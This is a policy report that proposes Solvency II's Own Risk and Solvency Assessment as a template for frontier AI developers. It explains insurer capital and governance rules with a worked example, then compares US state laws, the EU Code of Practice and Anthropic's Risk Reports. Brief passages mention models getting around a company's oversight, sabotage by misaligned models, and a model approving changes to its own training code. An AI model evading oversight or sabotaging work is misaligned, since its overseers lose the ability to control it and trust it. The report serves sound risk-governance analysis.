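# Solvency II's risk management function and Own Risk and Solvency Assessment as templates for AI developers

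## Solvency II and the reasons to look at it for AI

Solvency II is the European Union's regime for supervising insurance companies. *Private Capital Giants Target €80 Billion From EU's Insurance Regulatory Revamp* (Kehnscherper, Schwartzkopff and Duarte, 2026) puts the industry at €10 trillion. The regime governs how much capital an insurer must hold, how it must run itself, and what it must tell the authorities and the public. Every insurer must have a risk management function, which monitors risks across the whole company. It must also carry out an Own Risk and Solvency Assessment (ORSA), a forward-looking assessment of its own risks and the capital they require, and send the results to the public authority that supervises it.

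Whether the companies that train the most capable AI models could produce something similar depends a good deal on how much they resemble insurers.

### Why an insurer can fail years after a bad decision

Policyholders pay their premiums up front, but their claims may come years later or never. In the meantime, the insurer holds bonds, shares, property and cash to cover what it estimates it will owe. An insurer with assets of €1.2 billion that expects its policies to cost €1 billion appears to have €200 million to spare. If it priced those policies too low and the claims will come to €1.1 billion, it has only €100 million to spare. This can go unnoticed for years, because new premiums keep arriving and cover the claims that fall due.

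*The rationale for the prudential regulation and supervision of insurers*, a Bank of England article (Debbage and Dickinson, 2013), classes this delay as a source of moral hazard because it gives managers room to underprice policies or buy very risky assets at the policyholders' expense. Its example is HIH Insurance, an Australian company that dominated the market for builders' warranty cover, largely because it charged too little. HIH then set aside too little for claims and failed in 2001. Builders had to have this cover and no competitor could step in quickly, so the construction industry suffered along with the policyholders. The American group AIG was brought down by its dealings in derivatives and securities lending, not by its insurance underwriting.

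European supervisors studied cases of this kind before they designed Solvency II. *Prudential Supervision of Insurance Undertakings* (McDonnell, 2002) reports what their working group found in 21 detailed case studies, chosen after surveys of failures and near misses between 1996 and 2001. (Insurance people usually call it the Sharma report, after the group's chairman, Paul Sharma.) Every case involved a chain of causes that began with managers or owners who were incompetent, worked outside their field, lacked integrity, had conflicting aims or gave in to a parent company. Weak controls followed, then a bad decision about risk, then an outside event that turned the decision into losses. A booming stock market had helped some of the firms survive severe underwriting losses.

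The group concluded that supervisors needed tools for the whole chain, including management, and that the reform of insurance law should cover governance as well as capital. The supervisors studied insurers that had got into trouble and did not compare them with a matched set of sound ones, so the report cannot show how often poor management leads to failure. It does show that the shortage of capital in these cases came near the end of the chain.

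### The three pillars

The law that followed has three parts, called pillars. The European Commission's fact sheet, which Mondo Visione reposted, compares this structure to the Basel framework for banks.

Pillar 1 covers how to value assets and liabilities and how much capital to hold. An insurer's own funds are the capital it has available to absorb losses. Most of this is its assets minus its liabilities, so the insurer in the example above believes it has own funds of €200 million. The Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR) is the amount of own funds an insurer must hold to survive a year's losses with 99.5% probability. The European Union's *Directive 2009/138/EC* (2009) expresses this as a "Value-at-Risk". If L is the fall in own funds over the next twelve months, the SCR is the smallest amount for which P(L > SCR) is no more than 0.5%, or one case in 200. Most insurers calculate it with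 a common method, the standard formula, which sizes each category of risk separately and then combines them, allowing for the fact that they rarely all go wrong together. An insurer may use its own internal model if the supervisor approves it. The Minimum Capital Requirement is lower than the SCR, and an insurer loses its licence if its own funds fall below this minimum and it cannot restore them quickly.

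If the example insurer's SCR is €150 million, the insurer passes comfortably on its own figures but fails on the true ones. This is one reason why a capital rule is not enough on its own. Another is that the SCR covers only risks that an insurer can quantify, and its allowance for operational risk excludes strategic decisions and damage to reputation. According to the directive's preamble, "Some risks may only be properly addressed through governance requirements".

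Those requirements make up most of Pillar 2. Each insurer must have four key functions:

- The risk management function helps the company run its system for identifying, measuring and reporting risks, singly and in combination. Where there is an internal model, this function also designs and tests it.
- The compliance function advises the board on the law and on what changes in the law would do to the business.
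- The actuarial function coordinates the estimate of what the insurer owes its policyholders, checks the data and methods behind it, and compares past estimates with what happened.
- Internal audit examines whether the controls and the rest of the governance system work, and must be independent of the operations it examines.

A "function" here means a capacity to do certain tasks, and need not be a department. In a small, simple insurer, one person may hold several functions, but the person responsible for internal audit may not hold any other. The people who perform these functions must be competent and of good repute, and the insurer must tell the supervisor who is responsible for each.

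Pillar 2 also includes the ORSA and the supervisory review process, in which the supervisor examines an insurer's governance, risks and ORSA. The supervisor can order the insurer to fix weaknesses. In defined and exceptional cases, it can also impose a capital add-on, which is extra capital on top of the SCR.

Pillar 3 covers reporting and disclosure. Insurers send their supervisor the information it needs for its review, and once a year they publish a report on their solvency and financial condition.

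### From 2009 to the rules of 2027

The Commission opened the review that led to Solvency II in May 2001. The directive dates from 25 November 2009, and the regime came fully into force on 1 January 2016, according to *Solvency II* (2016) by BaFin, the German supervisor. Anyone who hopes to copy the regime for AI might bear in mind that it took nearly fifteen years to get from the first review to a working system.

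In December 2020, almost five years after Solvency II took effect, EIOPA (2020), the EU's authority for insurance and occupational pensions, told the Commission that the framework was working well overall and had significantly strengthened insurers' governance and risk management. EIOPA helps to run the system, so it has an interest in judging it favourably. Some insurers have failed under Solvency II, and the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) cites those failures as a reason for more consistent supervision across the member states.

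That directive amends the 2009 one. Member states must adopt the national rules by 29 January 2027 and apply them from the following day, so an insurer that completes an ORSA in December 2026 still works under the old text. The detailed rules under the directive arrived during 2026. The Commission published its amending regulation, (EU) 2026/269, on 18 February, according to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026), and EIOPA (2026) delivered the last of its guidelines and draft technical standards on 15 July. The amended text is the better template for AI because its preamble explicitly uses the ORSA to address risks that the capital rules handle badly, which are those that are hard to quantify or take longer than a year to appear. It gives climate change as an example.

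### What an AI developer shares with an insurer

In this report, a frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale; California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident. Internal use is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, including before release. Mehta (2026) observes in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* that internal use often comes before any release and involves the most capable versions, while most regulation applies only once a product is released. Just as assessing each insurance product AIG sold would have missed the activities that caused its collapse, assessing each AI model at release could miss what the developer does with its models internally.

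One reason to borrow from insurance regulation is that AI developers know more about their models than regulators do. A developer knows what its newest model can do, how its staff use it and which tests went badly, often months before anyone outside the company does. Wills points out in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that governments already use supervision in fields where companies have more expertise than the state, such as aviation, nuclear power and drug safety. An authority writing detailed technical rules for frontier models would be working from old information. Instead, it can require the company to assess itself and can then question the result, which is roughly how an ORSA works.

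The worst losses are also rare. An insurer that runs exactly the risk the SCR allows, a 0.5% chance of ruin each year, has a 95% chance of surviving ten years if the years are treated as independent. An insurer that runs four times that risk still has an 82% chance. Ten good years are therefore weak evidence of which risk an insurer is running, and managers who judge by experience will feel safe in either case. The same is true of any company whose main danger is a rare disaster, and a duty to assess that danger forces managers to think about something their own experience would let them ignore.

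The company also does not bear all of the loss. HIH's shareholders could lose what they had invested, but they did not pay for the idle building sites. With frontier AI, the loss that falls on others could be far larger. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, describes developers as "judgment-proof" against catastrophic losses, meaning the damage could exceed anything a court could make them pay. Beyond that point, the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer no further reason to be careful.

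Supervision still carries risks. Wills warns that officials may defer too much to an industry that pays far better than the state, that they may use their discretion arbitrarily, and that the confidential information they hold makes them a target for hackers. The hacking risk seems especially awkward for AI, since an honest account of how a model could cause a catastrophe would be dangerous if stolen.

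### Where the comparison breaks down

Insurers estimate their losses from long records of claims and prices, but there is no such record of AI catastrophes. An insurer can use its own funds to pay a claim on a burnt warehouse, but no sum of money can compensate for the deaths of thousands of people. An AI developer's products also change within months. Mehta would measure AI risk over weeks to a few quarters, whereas banking rules use cycles of several years.

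These differences mainly make Pillar 1 hard to apply to AI, because an SCR would need a probability distribution of losses that nobody can currently supply. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) similarly finds that the well-established methods other safety-critical industries use to calculate the probability of accidents are of limited use for frontier AI.

Pillar 2 looks easier to apply to AI developers. A company can have an independent risk function, and a board that must think through how the company could cause a disaster, without having a capital figure. The European Union's 2009 directive states that the ORSA "shall not serve to calculate a capital requirement". But an insurer's ORSA still relies on the capital rules, because it has to examine whether the insurer complies with them and how well their assumptions fit its business. Without the SCR, the assessment would lose its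 benchmark, so much depends on whether something else can serve as one.

The rest of risk management is also difficult to transfer to AI. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) examined each stage of the process, from planning to mitigation, and found unresolved problems at every one. They write that the technology moves too fast for a stable scientific consensus, and that developers' emerging safety practices are often out of line with established risk management or may even undermine it. An ORSA for AI would therefore rely on shaky methods, but these problems are also a reason to adopt habits from an industry that has managed risk for longer.

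### Who has proposed it

As of December 2026, no one appears to have worked out a proposal for an ORSA for AI developers, though the parts of one exist separately. Several laws and commitments already call for developers to assess large-scale risks, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that they mostly do not specify the method. The advocacy group ARI (2026) counts three US states that have passed laws on developers' safety frameworks. It wants the federal government to hold published frameworks to minimum standards.

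Wills's proposal comes close on the supervisor's side. Under his scheme, which is based on bank supervision, the law would forbid certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. The developer would then report regularly on its activities, safety measures and test results. Supervisors could ask for more information, sit in on internal meetings, delay a release or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence. Wills does not ask the developer to assess its own total risk periodically against limits its board has approved, which is the core of an ORSA.

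Mehta's proposal has the most similar mechanism, and it too comes from banking. It adapts the Basel III rules to internal use. Developers and others would send structured reports to a government clearinghouse, and three common metrics would determine how large a safety "buffer" each model needs, made up of measures such as extra testing, outside audits and slower deployment. The authority would set the metrics and the company would supply the figures, whereas in an ORSA the company chooses methods that suit its own risks and has to defend them. The two designs could therefore complement each other.

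Other proposals would have AI developers buy insurance, and the shared vocabulary makes them easy to confuse with proposals for an ORSA. Trout wants mandatory cover like that for nuclear power. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers compulsory liability insurance to safety auditors chosen by the developers, arguing that an insurer puts its own capital behind its judgment. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) treats ordinary insurance as unable to handle the extreme risks and proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if the disaster happens. In all of these, an outsider prices the risk and carries some of the loss. In an ORSA, the company assesses itself and an authority reads the result, but no loss is transferred.

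Insurance Journal's *California Finalizes Long-Term Solvency Requirements for Insurers* (2026) reports that California will require insurers to assess how AI, along with climate and cyber threats, could affect their finances. The rule applies to insurers, not AI developers, and addresses only harm to the insurers' own balance sheets.

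## How an insurer carries out an ORSA

Article 45 of the 2009 directive requires insurers to carry out an ORSA. The article, which is less than a page long, specifies what an insurer must assess and what it must do with the results, but covers the method only briefly. The guidelines in EIOPA's *Final Report on Public Consultation No. 14/017* (2015) describe the process more fully. A delegated regulation, which contains the European Commission's detailed rules under the directive, sets out what insurers must send the supervisor.

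### What Article 45 requires

In an ORSA, an insurer must estimate its overall solvency needs, which are the capital and other means it believes its risks and plans require. This estimate may be well above or below the SCR, because the insurer chooses its own time horizon and degree of caution. The insurer must take account of its business strategy, particular risks and risk tolerance limits. A risk tolerance limit is the most risk of a given kind that the board has agreed to accept, such as a loss of €30 million from any one storm. The insurer must consider risks it could face as well as those it already faces. If it plans to start selling travel insurance next year, this year's assessment should include the risks of doing so.

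The insurer must also check that it complies continuously with the capital requirements and with the rules on technical provisions, which are the sums it sets aside for what it expects to owe policyholders. An insurer that passes in December may fail by September if it has grown quickly or its investments have lost value. Insurers that use special adjustments that lower the reported value of their long-term liabilities must do this check with and without the adjustments, so the board can see how much the company's solvency depends on them.

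The insurer also assesses how far its own risks depart from the assumptions behind the SCR. The standard formula reflects a typical European insurer. A company that insures houses almost entirely in one river valley could lose far more in a flood than the formula allows for, so meeting the SCR would not assure its board that it holds enough capital. EIOPA lets the insurer start with a qualitative comparison of its business with the assumptions, and quantify the difference only if it looks significant. An insurer with an internal model has to ask the same questions about that model.

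Under Article 45(4), the insurer must treat the ORSA as an integral part of its business strategy and take it into account in its strategic decisions on an ongoing basis. EIOPA's guidelines list capital management, business planning and product design as the minimum areas where this applies. An insurer that approves a growth plan in March and first considers its risks in November defeats the purpose of this requirement, even if it files its ORSA report on time. According to a guide to Solvency II by the law firm Skadden, the UK's supervisor likewise expects a "feedback loop" in which the results directly influence risk management, strategy and capital planning.

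The ORSA does not set a capital requirement (Article 45(7)). If an insurer with an SCR of €150 million concludes that it needs €200 million, its legal requirement stays at €150 million unless the supervisor separately imposes a capital add-on. This makes it easier for the insurer to be candid, because managers would have a strong reason to record fewer concerns if each one automatically raised the requirement. Candor can still lead to a higher requirement, since the supervisor reads the results and a significant departure from the SCR's assumptions is one of the grounds for an add-on.

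### The policy, the board and the projection

EIOPA addresses its guidelines to national supervisors, which had two months to declare whether they would comply and, if not, why. Respondents to the consultation objected that EU law did not prescribe the documentation and stress tests in the draft. EIOPA accepted that some of the requirements do not follow from Article 45, but replied that insurers cannot plan for the future without analysing scenarios, including very unfavourable ones. That seems right in substance. Still, much of the ORSA as insurers know it rests on guidance, and a law on AI that copied only Article 45 would omit much of it.

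Respondents also worried about the burden on small insurers. EIOPA answered that it did not intend small, simple insurers to make their assessment of overall solvency needs more complex than their SCR calculation. But it refused to apply that limit to all insurers, because some have risks that the SCR calculation handles too crudely.

The process begins with a written policy, which the board approves. In it, the insurer describes its procedures, sets data standards, explains how its risks, risk tolerance limits and overall solvency needs relate to one another, and states how often it will run each kind of test. It must also justify how often it carries out the full assessment, given how volatile its overall solvency needs are relative to its capital, and specify the circumstances in which it would repeat the assessment early.

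The board approves the policy, and EIOPA also expects it to steer how staff carry out the assessment and to challenge the results. The draft guidelines in EIOPA's *Consultation Paper on the proposal for Guidelines on system of governance* (2014) also make the board responsible for setting the company's risk appetite and overall risk tolerance limits. The insurer should document how the board's decisions took account of information from the risk management system. Skadden advises making the ORSA a standing item at the relevant board and committee meetings and recording the discussion in the minutes. Good minutes would show which assumption a director questioned and what the staff changed as a result, since the final figures don't show this.

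Staff project the business over the planning period, often three to five years. EIOPA asks them to cover the quality of own funds throughout that period as well as the amount, because some kinds of capital expire. Suppose €20 million of an insurer's own funds is a long-term loan, which counts as capital because the lender gets paid only after the policyholders. If the insurer has to repay the loan in the second year, its projection must show own funds falling by €20 million then, or new capital replacing the loan. The actuarial function advises on whether the technical provisions will continue to meet the rules and how uncertain those provisions are. When an insurer assesses its overall solvency needs, it may value its assets and liabilities differently from Solvency II, but it has to explain why its method suits the business better and estimate the difference it makes.

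The assessment can cover a much longer period than the business plan. According to Skadden, the UK supervisor expects insurers to consider risks over the "ultimate time horizon", which lasts until they have met all their obligations to policyholders. For a life insurer, that may take decades.

An insurer must also deal with risks that it cannot quantify. EIOPA wants it to describe what it would need besides capital to handle them. For example, more capital would do little about a scandal that drives customers away, so a useful assessment of that risk would probably focus on the controls that make a scandal less likely and on who would take charge if one broke.

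### Stress tests and reverse stress tests

The projection shows what happens if the plan works. EIOPA therefore asks insurers, where appropriate, to subject their material risks to a sufficiently wide range of stress tests or scenario analyses. In a stress test, staff assume a bad event, such as a severe storm or a 40% fall in share prices, and calculate the own funds left afterwards. In a sensitivity analysis, they change one assumption, such as the inflation rate for building repairs, and see how much the result changes.

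A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the events that could cause it. Staff decide what counts as failure, which might be own funds below the SCR, running out of cash or a refusal by brokers to sell the company's policies. They calculate how large a loss, or how long an interruption, would cause it. Then they look for events that could do so and ask whether any of them is likely enough to need action now. They should look for combinations as well as single events. A company that could survive either a storm or the failure of its reinsurer (an insurer that covers other insurers) might not survive a storm that makes its reinsurer fail.

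The result of an ordinary stress test depends on who picks the stress. Even in good faith, managers can choose events that they already know the company would survive. They cannot do that in a reverse stress test, which works backwards from the company's failure. The method does not give the probability of any scenario, and it cannot uncover a cause that nobody involved has thought of. But it needs only a definition of failure, so a company without a capital requirement could use it too.

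### The record and the reports

The insurer must keep a record of each ORSA and its outcome. Once the board has approved the results, the insurer tells all relevant staff at least what the results and conclusions are. It documents the assessment in an internal report and writes a separate one for the supervisor. The delegated regulation, which EIOPA reproduces in its online rulebook, requires the supervisory report to contain:

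- the results, in words and figures, and the insurer's conclusions from them
- the methods and main assumptions
- the insurer's overall solvency needs, compared with the regulatory capital requirements and its own funds
- a description of how far the SCR calculation misses risks that the insurer can quantify, with figures if the gap is significant

The comparison of capital figures is probably the most useful item for a reader in a hurry. It shows how much capital the insurer thinks it needs, how much the law requires and how much the insurer has.

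The insurer must send this report within two weeks of concluding the assessment, according to EIOPA's *Deadlines*, the rulebook page on Article 312 of the delegated regulation. The rules do not fix a time of year. Asked whether the 2016 report had to arrive by mid-January 2017, EIOPA replied that its guideline on frequency called for an ORSA at least once a year but prescribed no concrete timeline. The insurer therefore decides when the two weeks begin. A board that disliked the results could delay the report by asking for more work, although the expectation of one assessment a year limits the delay.

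### An example with numbers

A hypothetical insurer sells home insurance along a stretch of coast. It has own funds of €160 million and an SCR of €100 million, so its solvency ratio (own funds divided by the SCR) is 160%. It plans to sell many more policies, which will raise the SCR to €120 million by the end of the plan. It will pay out its profits as dividends, so its own funds will stay at €160 million. The board wants the ratio to stay above its risk tolerance limit of 130%, even after a severe storm.

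At the end of the plan, the ratio is 160/120, or 133%. That meets the legal requirement and the board's limit, so a board that looked only at this ratio would approve the plan.

The staff then assume a storm that costs €45 million. For simplicity, this example keeps the SCR at €120 million. Own funds fall to €115 million and the ratio to 115/120, or 96%. The insurer could still pay its claims, but it would breach both the SCR and its own limit and have to show the supervisor how it intended to recover.

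The insurer can now calculate its overall solvency needs. To have a ratio of 130% after the storm, it must have 1.3 × 120 = €156 million left, so it needs 156 + 45 = €201 million beforehand. It has €160 million and is therefore €41 million short. If the board had accepted a ratio of 100% after the storm, the insurer would have needed €165 million and been only €5 million short. The board's choice of limit therefore changes the capital needed by €36 million, compared with the €45 million the storm costs.

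Cancelling the growth would not be enough. The SCR would stay at €100 million, but the same storm loss would bring the ratio down to 115%. The loss would be somewhat smaller with fewer houses insured, but it would have to fall to €30 million to meet the limit. Raising €41 million from shareholders would work, if they agreed.

The staff also look at reinsurance. For €3 million, a reinsurer would take €20 million of the storm loss, and the SCR at the end of the plan would fall by €25 million to €95 million. After the storm, the insurer would have 160 − 3 − 25 = €132 million, and its ratio would be 132/95, or 139%.

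| Situation | Own funds (€ million) | SCR (€ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 160 | 100 | 160% |
| End of plan | 160 | 120 | 133% |
| End of plan, after the storm | 115 | 120 | 96% |
| No growth, after the storm | 115 | 100 | 115% |
| End of plan with reinsurance, after the storm | 132 | 95 | 139% |

Because of the ORSA, the board approves the growth plan only on condition that the company buys the reinsurance first. Based on the 133% alone, it would have approved the same growth without further protection. With the reinsurance, overall solvency needs drop from €201 million to €151.5 million, which the insurer's €160 million covers.

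A reverse stress test of the new plan would show that if the reinsurer failed in the same storm, the insurer would bear the full €45 million, having already spent €3 million on the cover. Without the cover, its SCR would go back up to €120 million. The ratio would be 112/120, or 93%, slightly worse than if it had never bought the reinsurance. The board might respond by dividing the contract among several reinsurers or asking for collateral.

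### When risks change between assessments

Article 45(5) requires an insurer to repeat the ORSA without delay after any significant change in its risk profile. The article does not define "significant", so the list of circumstances in the insurer's policy matters. The coastal insurer might list losing its reinsurer, buying another company and entering a new type of insurance. It could also require a new assessment if its SCR rose above about €101 million, because its ratio after the storm would then fall below 130% even with the reinsurance in place.

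A numerical trigger for an early ORSA is harder for managers to dispute than a generally worded one, but it covers only the changes that someone foresaw, so an insurer needs both. The insurer reports the results of an early ORSA to the supervisor, as it does for a scheduled one. For AI developers, whose products can change several times a year, a rule for early assessments might matter more than the annual date.

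### What changes in January 2027

From 30 January 2027, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) will replace "regularly" with "annually" in Article 45. EIOPA's guidelines already called for at least one ORSA a year, so most insurers will notice little difference, but the annual cycle will become a legal requirement.

Small and non-complex insurers may carry out the assessment every two years, as may certain captive insurers, which an industrial or commercial group owns to insure its own risks. Other insurers can ask their supervisor for permission to do the same, but they must give reasons and declare that they plan no strategic change affecting their risks in the next three years. The supervisor can require a small insurer or a captive to carry out the assessment more often, and every insurer must still repeat it after a significant change.

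Every insurer will have to analyse the state of the economy and how it might develop, in detail proportionate to the insurer's size and risks. The analysis must cover at least interest rates, market indices, inflation, links with other financial companies, and catastrophes such as pandemics. Insurers with material exposure to climate change must also include long-term climate scenarios.

Another new requirement is to assess whether the insurer can pay what it owes on time, even under stress. The solvency ratio does not measure this. The coastal insurer would have €132 million of own funds after the storm, but it could still struggle to pay for thousands of new roofs if most of its money were invested in office buildings.

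Supervisors gain the power to request an analysis of systemic risk, meaning risk to the financial system as a whole. They must give reasons, and they cannot request it from small insurers or those with permission to skip it. The insurer must consider how problems such as herd behaviour among investors could affect it, and which of its own activities could disturb the economy or financial markets. For example, a large life insurer that had to sell billions of euros of bonds in a crisis could push down their price for every other holder. According to the preamble, supervisors should combine the results from different insurers and tell them what to consider in future assessments.

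This amendment is the closest of them all to an AI developer's problem, because the insurer has to assess the harm its activities could do to the wider economy as well as the losses it could suffer itself. However, the insurer only has to do this if the supervisor asks, so the supervisor must already have some idea of where the danger lies.

The deadline for the supervisory report is less clear. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) still requires insurers to send a report, in searchable electronic form, whenever they perform an ORSA, but its new Article 312 does not include the two-week deadline. The law firm Ashurst expects this regulation, now numbered (EU) 2026/269, to apply from the same day as the directive. The amended directive sets a general deadline for annual information of 16 weeks after the end of the financial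 year. That deadline is poorly suited to an ORSA, which an insurer can finish in any month, so insurers planning one for 2027 should ask their supervisor which date applies.

EIOPA's guidelines may also become shorter. In April, EIOPA (2026) proposed cuts to 13 sets of guidelines, including the set on the ORSA, and took comments until 8 July. The final guidelines it published a week later covered other subjects, so the 2015 ORSA guidelines remain in use.

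EIOPA's proposal would delete about 83 of 294 guidelines, according to *EIOPA Consultation on the Shortening of Solvency II Guidelines* (Hadjistyllis, 2026), written for the Actuarial Association of Europe. EIOPA considers them redundant because the revised rules cover the same ground or because insurers already follow the practice. The actuaries object that insurers may follow the practice consistently only because the guideline exists, which is hard to test while the guidelines remain in force. Even if EIOPA is right about insurers, they have had more than ten years to learn these habits from the longer text, and AI developers would be starting without them.

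## What AI developers already report, compared with an ORSA

AI developers already write a good deal about catastrophic risk, partly because California and the EU require it. Most of this writing covers a single model or kind of use, whereas an ORSA covers the whole company and its plans. The closest AI equivalent is probably a report that Anthropic publishes under a voluntary policy.

### What SB 53 requires

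The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

Such a company must publish a frontier AI framework, its policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. The framework must address ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous, the resulting safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The company must comply with its framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

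When the company releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. The report contains basic facts, such as the model's intended uses, and summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outsiders' role in them. The duty applies on release, so a model that only the company's own staff use never needs a report. Giving a model to a third party mainly for testing does not count as a release either.

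The company has a separate duty to send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are confidential, and companies submit them through the same portal as incident reports, according to the Cal OES web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

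### Does "any assessment" oblige a developer to make one?

On its own, the sentence about summaries does not require a company to make any assessments. A company that must send a summary of "any assessment" only has to summarize the assessments it has made, and "every three months" only sets when the summary is due. Elsewhere, the law tells Cal OES to set up a channel for "summaries of any assessments", and this vague plural also suggests that the legislature did not have one fixed quarterly assessment in mind.

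The rules on frameworks close part of the gap. The developer must describe how it approaches "assessing and managing catastrophic risk" from internal use, and then comply with that description. A framework that ruled out such assessments would probably not meet this requirement. The developer must also describe how it reviews assessments when it decides whether to use a model extensively inside the company. Together, these provisions seem to require a developer to have a method for assessing internal use and to apply it whenever its framework says so.

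The developer decides when an assessment is required. Suppose its framework requires one whenever staff start using a new model extensively. In March, the developer lets a model it has had for months approve changes to the model's own training code without human review. The risk has changed a great deal, but the model is not new, so the framework requires no assessment and the developer may have none to summarise in June.

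SB 53 also sets no minimum content for these assessments. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

Insurance law avoids the problem because Article 45 requires insurers to carry out the assessment and, separately, to report the results. A legislature could do the same for AI with one sentence requiring developers to assess the catastrophic risk from internal use at fixed intervals and after any significant change.

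### New York and Illinois

Both states adopted California's wording on summaries of "any assessment", so the same weakness applies there.

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's frontier AI law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer needs the authority's agreement to report less often than every three months. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office in the New York Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers, so this office has the most obvious source of advice on reading self-assessments of all the authorities that receive such reports.

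Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Its law goes further than the other two because developers must hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the text the governor signed, starts the framework and audit duties a year later. Under that bill, the auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the law and on the state of its internal controls. An auditor could therefore give a clean report to a developer that fully followed its framework but badly underestimated its risks.

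California's requirements may also change. On 18 November 2026, the Governor's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

There is a case for requiring only disclosure for now. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against detailed technical standards, but a weaker one against an ORSA, which lets the company choose its method.

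### Model Reports under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose what it calls systemic risk. As Stelling and colleagues explain, a company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice. Under Commitment 7 of the Code's safety and security chapter, published in 2025, a signatory gives the EU AI Office a Model Report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report contains:

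- a description of the model and its uses, including its use in developing other models
- the signatory's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, with the safety margins it has allowed and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold
- an account of how it identified, analysed and reduced the risks, with test results
- available reports from outside evaluators
- any material change the model makes to the wider risk landscape, such as showing a new way to improve capabilities

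Signatories must list the conditions under which their reasons would fail. This is close to a reverse stress test, because they have to work out in advance what would make their conclusion wrong.

A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification. This could happen because one of the listed conditions has arisen, the model has gained new tools, a serious incident or near miss has occurred, or there is new evidence that the original tests were unreliable. If the signatory plans to change the model itself, it must finish updating the report before releasing the changed version. For its most capable models on the market, it must send an updated report at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

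These triggers are more precise than the "significant change" in Article 45(5). But the duty starts only when a model goes on the market, so a company would generally not need a Model Report for a model that it used for a year to run its own research and never sold.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

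Each report covers all the models the company has released by a given date, which may be no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models if they could pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than models in earlier reports. That includes, at a minimum, any model the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The policy lists four threats that every report must address:

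- help with making known types of chemical or biological weapons
- help with developing new ones
- sabotage by misaligned models in high-stakes settings
- automated research that dramatically speeds up progress in AI or other sensitive fields

For each threat, the company describes its evidence, its safeguards and the risk that remains. It then gives an overall assessment and explains whether the benefits justify the risks. It must also review its actions since the last report, including decisions to use new models internally and cases where its safeguards differed from what it had described.

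This look-back has already revealed a serious lapse. In the second report, the *Risk Report* (2026) for August, Anthropic disclosed that it had run 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months with its bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic also revised the favourable assessment it had given itself in February. A report written when a model is released could not have included this lapse, because the failure was in how the company ran its safeguards from month to month.

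Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages and discusses an unreleased model, Model 2, that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The rating for misalignment risk rose from "very low" to "low", according to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic is less confident in it because the company's best tests no longer distinguish between strong models.

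METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the chapter on automated research in both reports. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, and objected in particular to a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

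The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework organise risk assessment around particular models and the capability thresholds those models might reach. Under both, a new model triggers an assessment, whereas Anthropic's Risk Reports follow a regular schedule, as an ORSA does.

### The comparison, item by item

| | ORSA | State-law summaries of internal use | EU Model Report | Anthropic's Risk Report |
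|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit assessed | Whole company | Internal use of frontier models | Usually one model | Released models and some internal ones |
| Frequency | At least once a year | Every three months or another agreed or notified schedule | At release, then usually every six months for the most capable models | Every three to six months |
| Time horizon | Business plan, often three to five years, or longer | None set | None set, but foreseeable conditions that would undo the conclusion | Mainly the situation on the coverage date |
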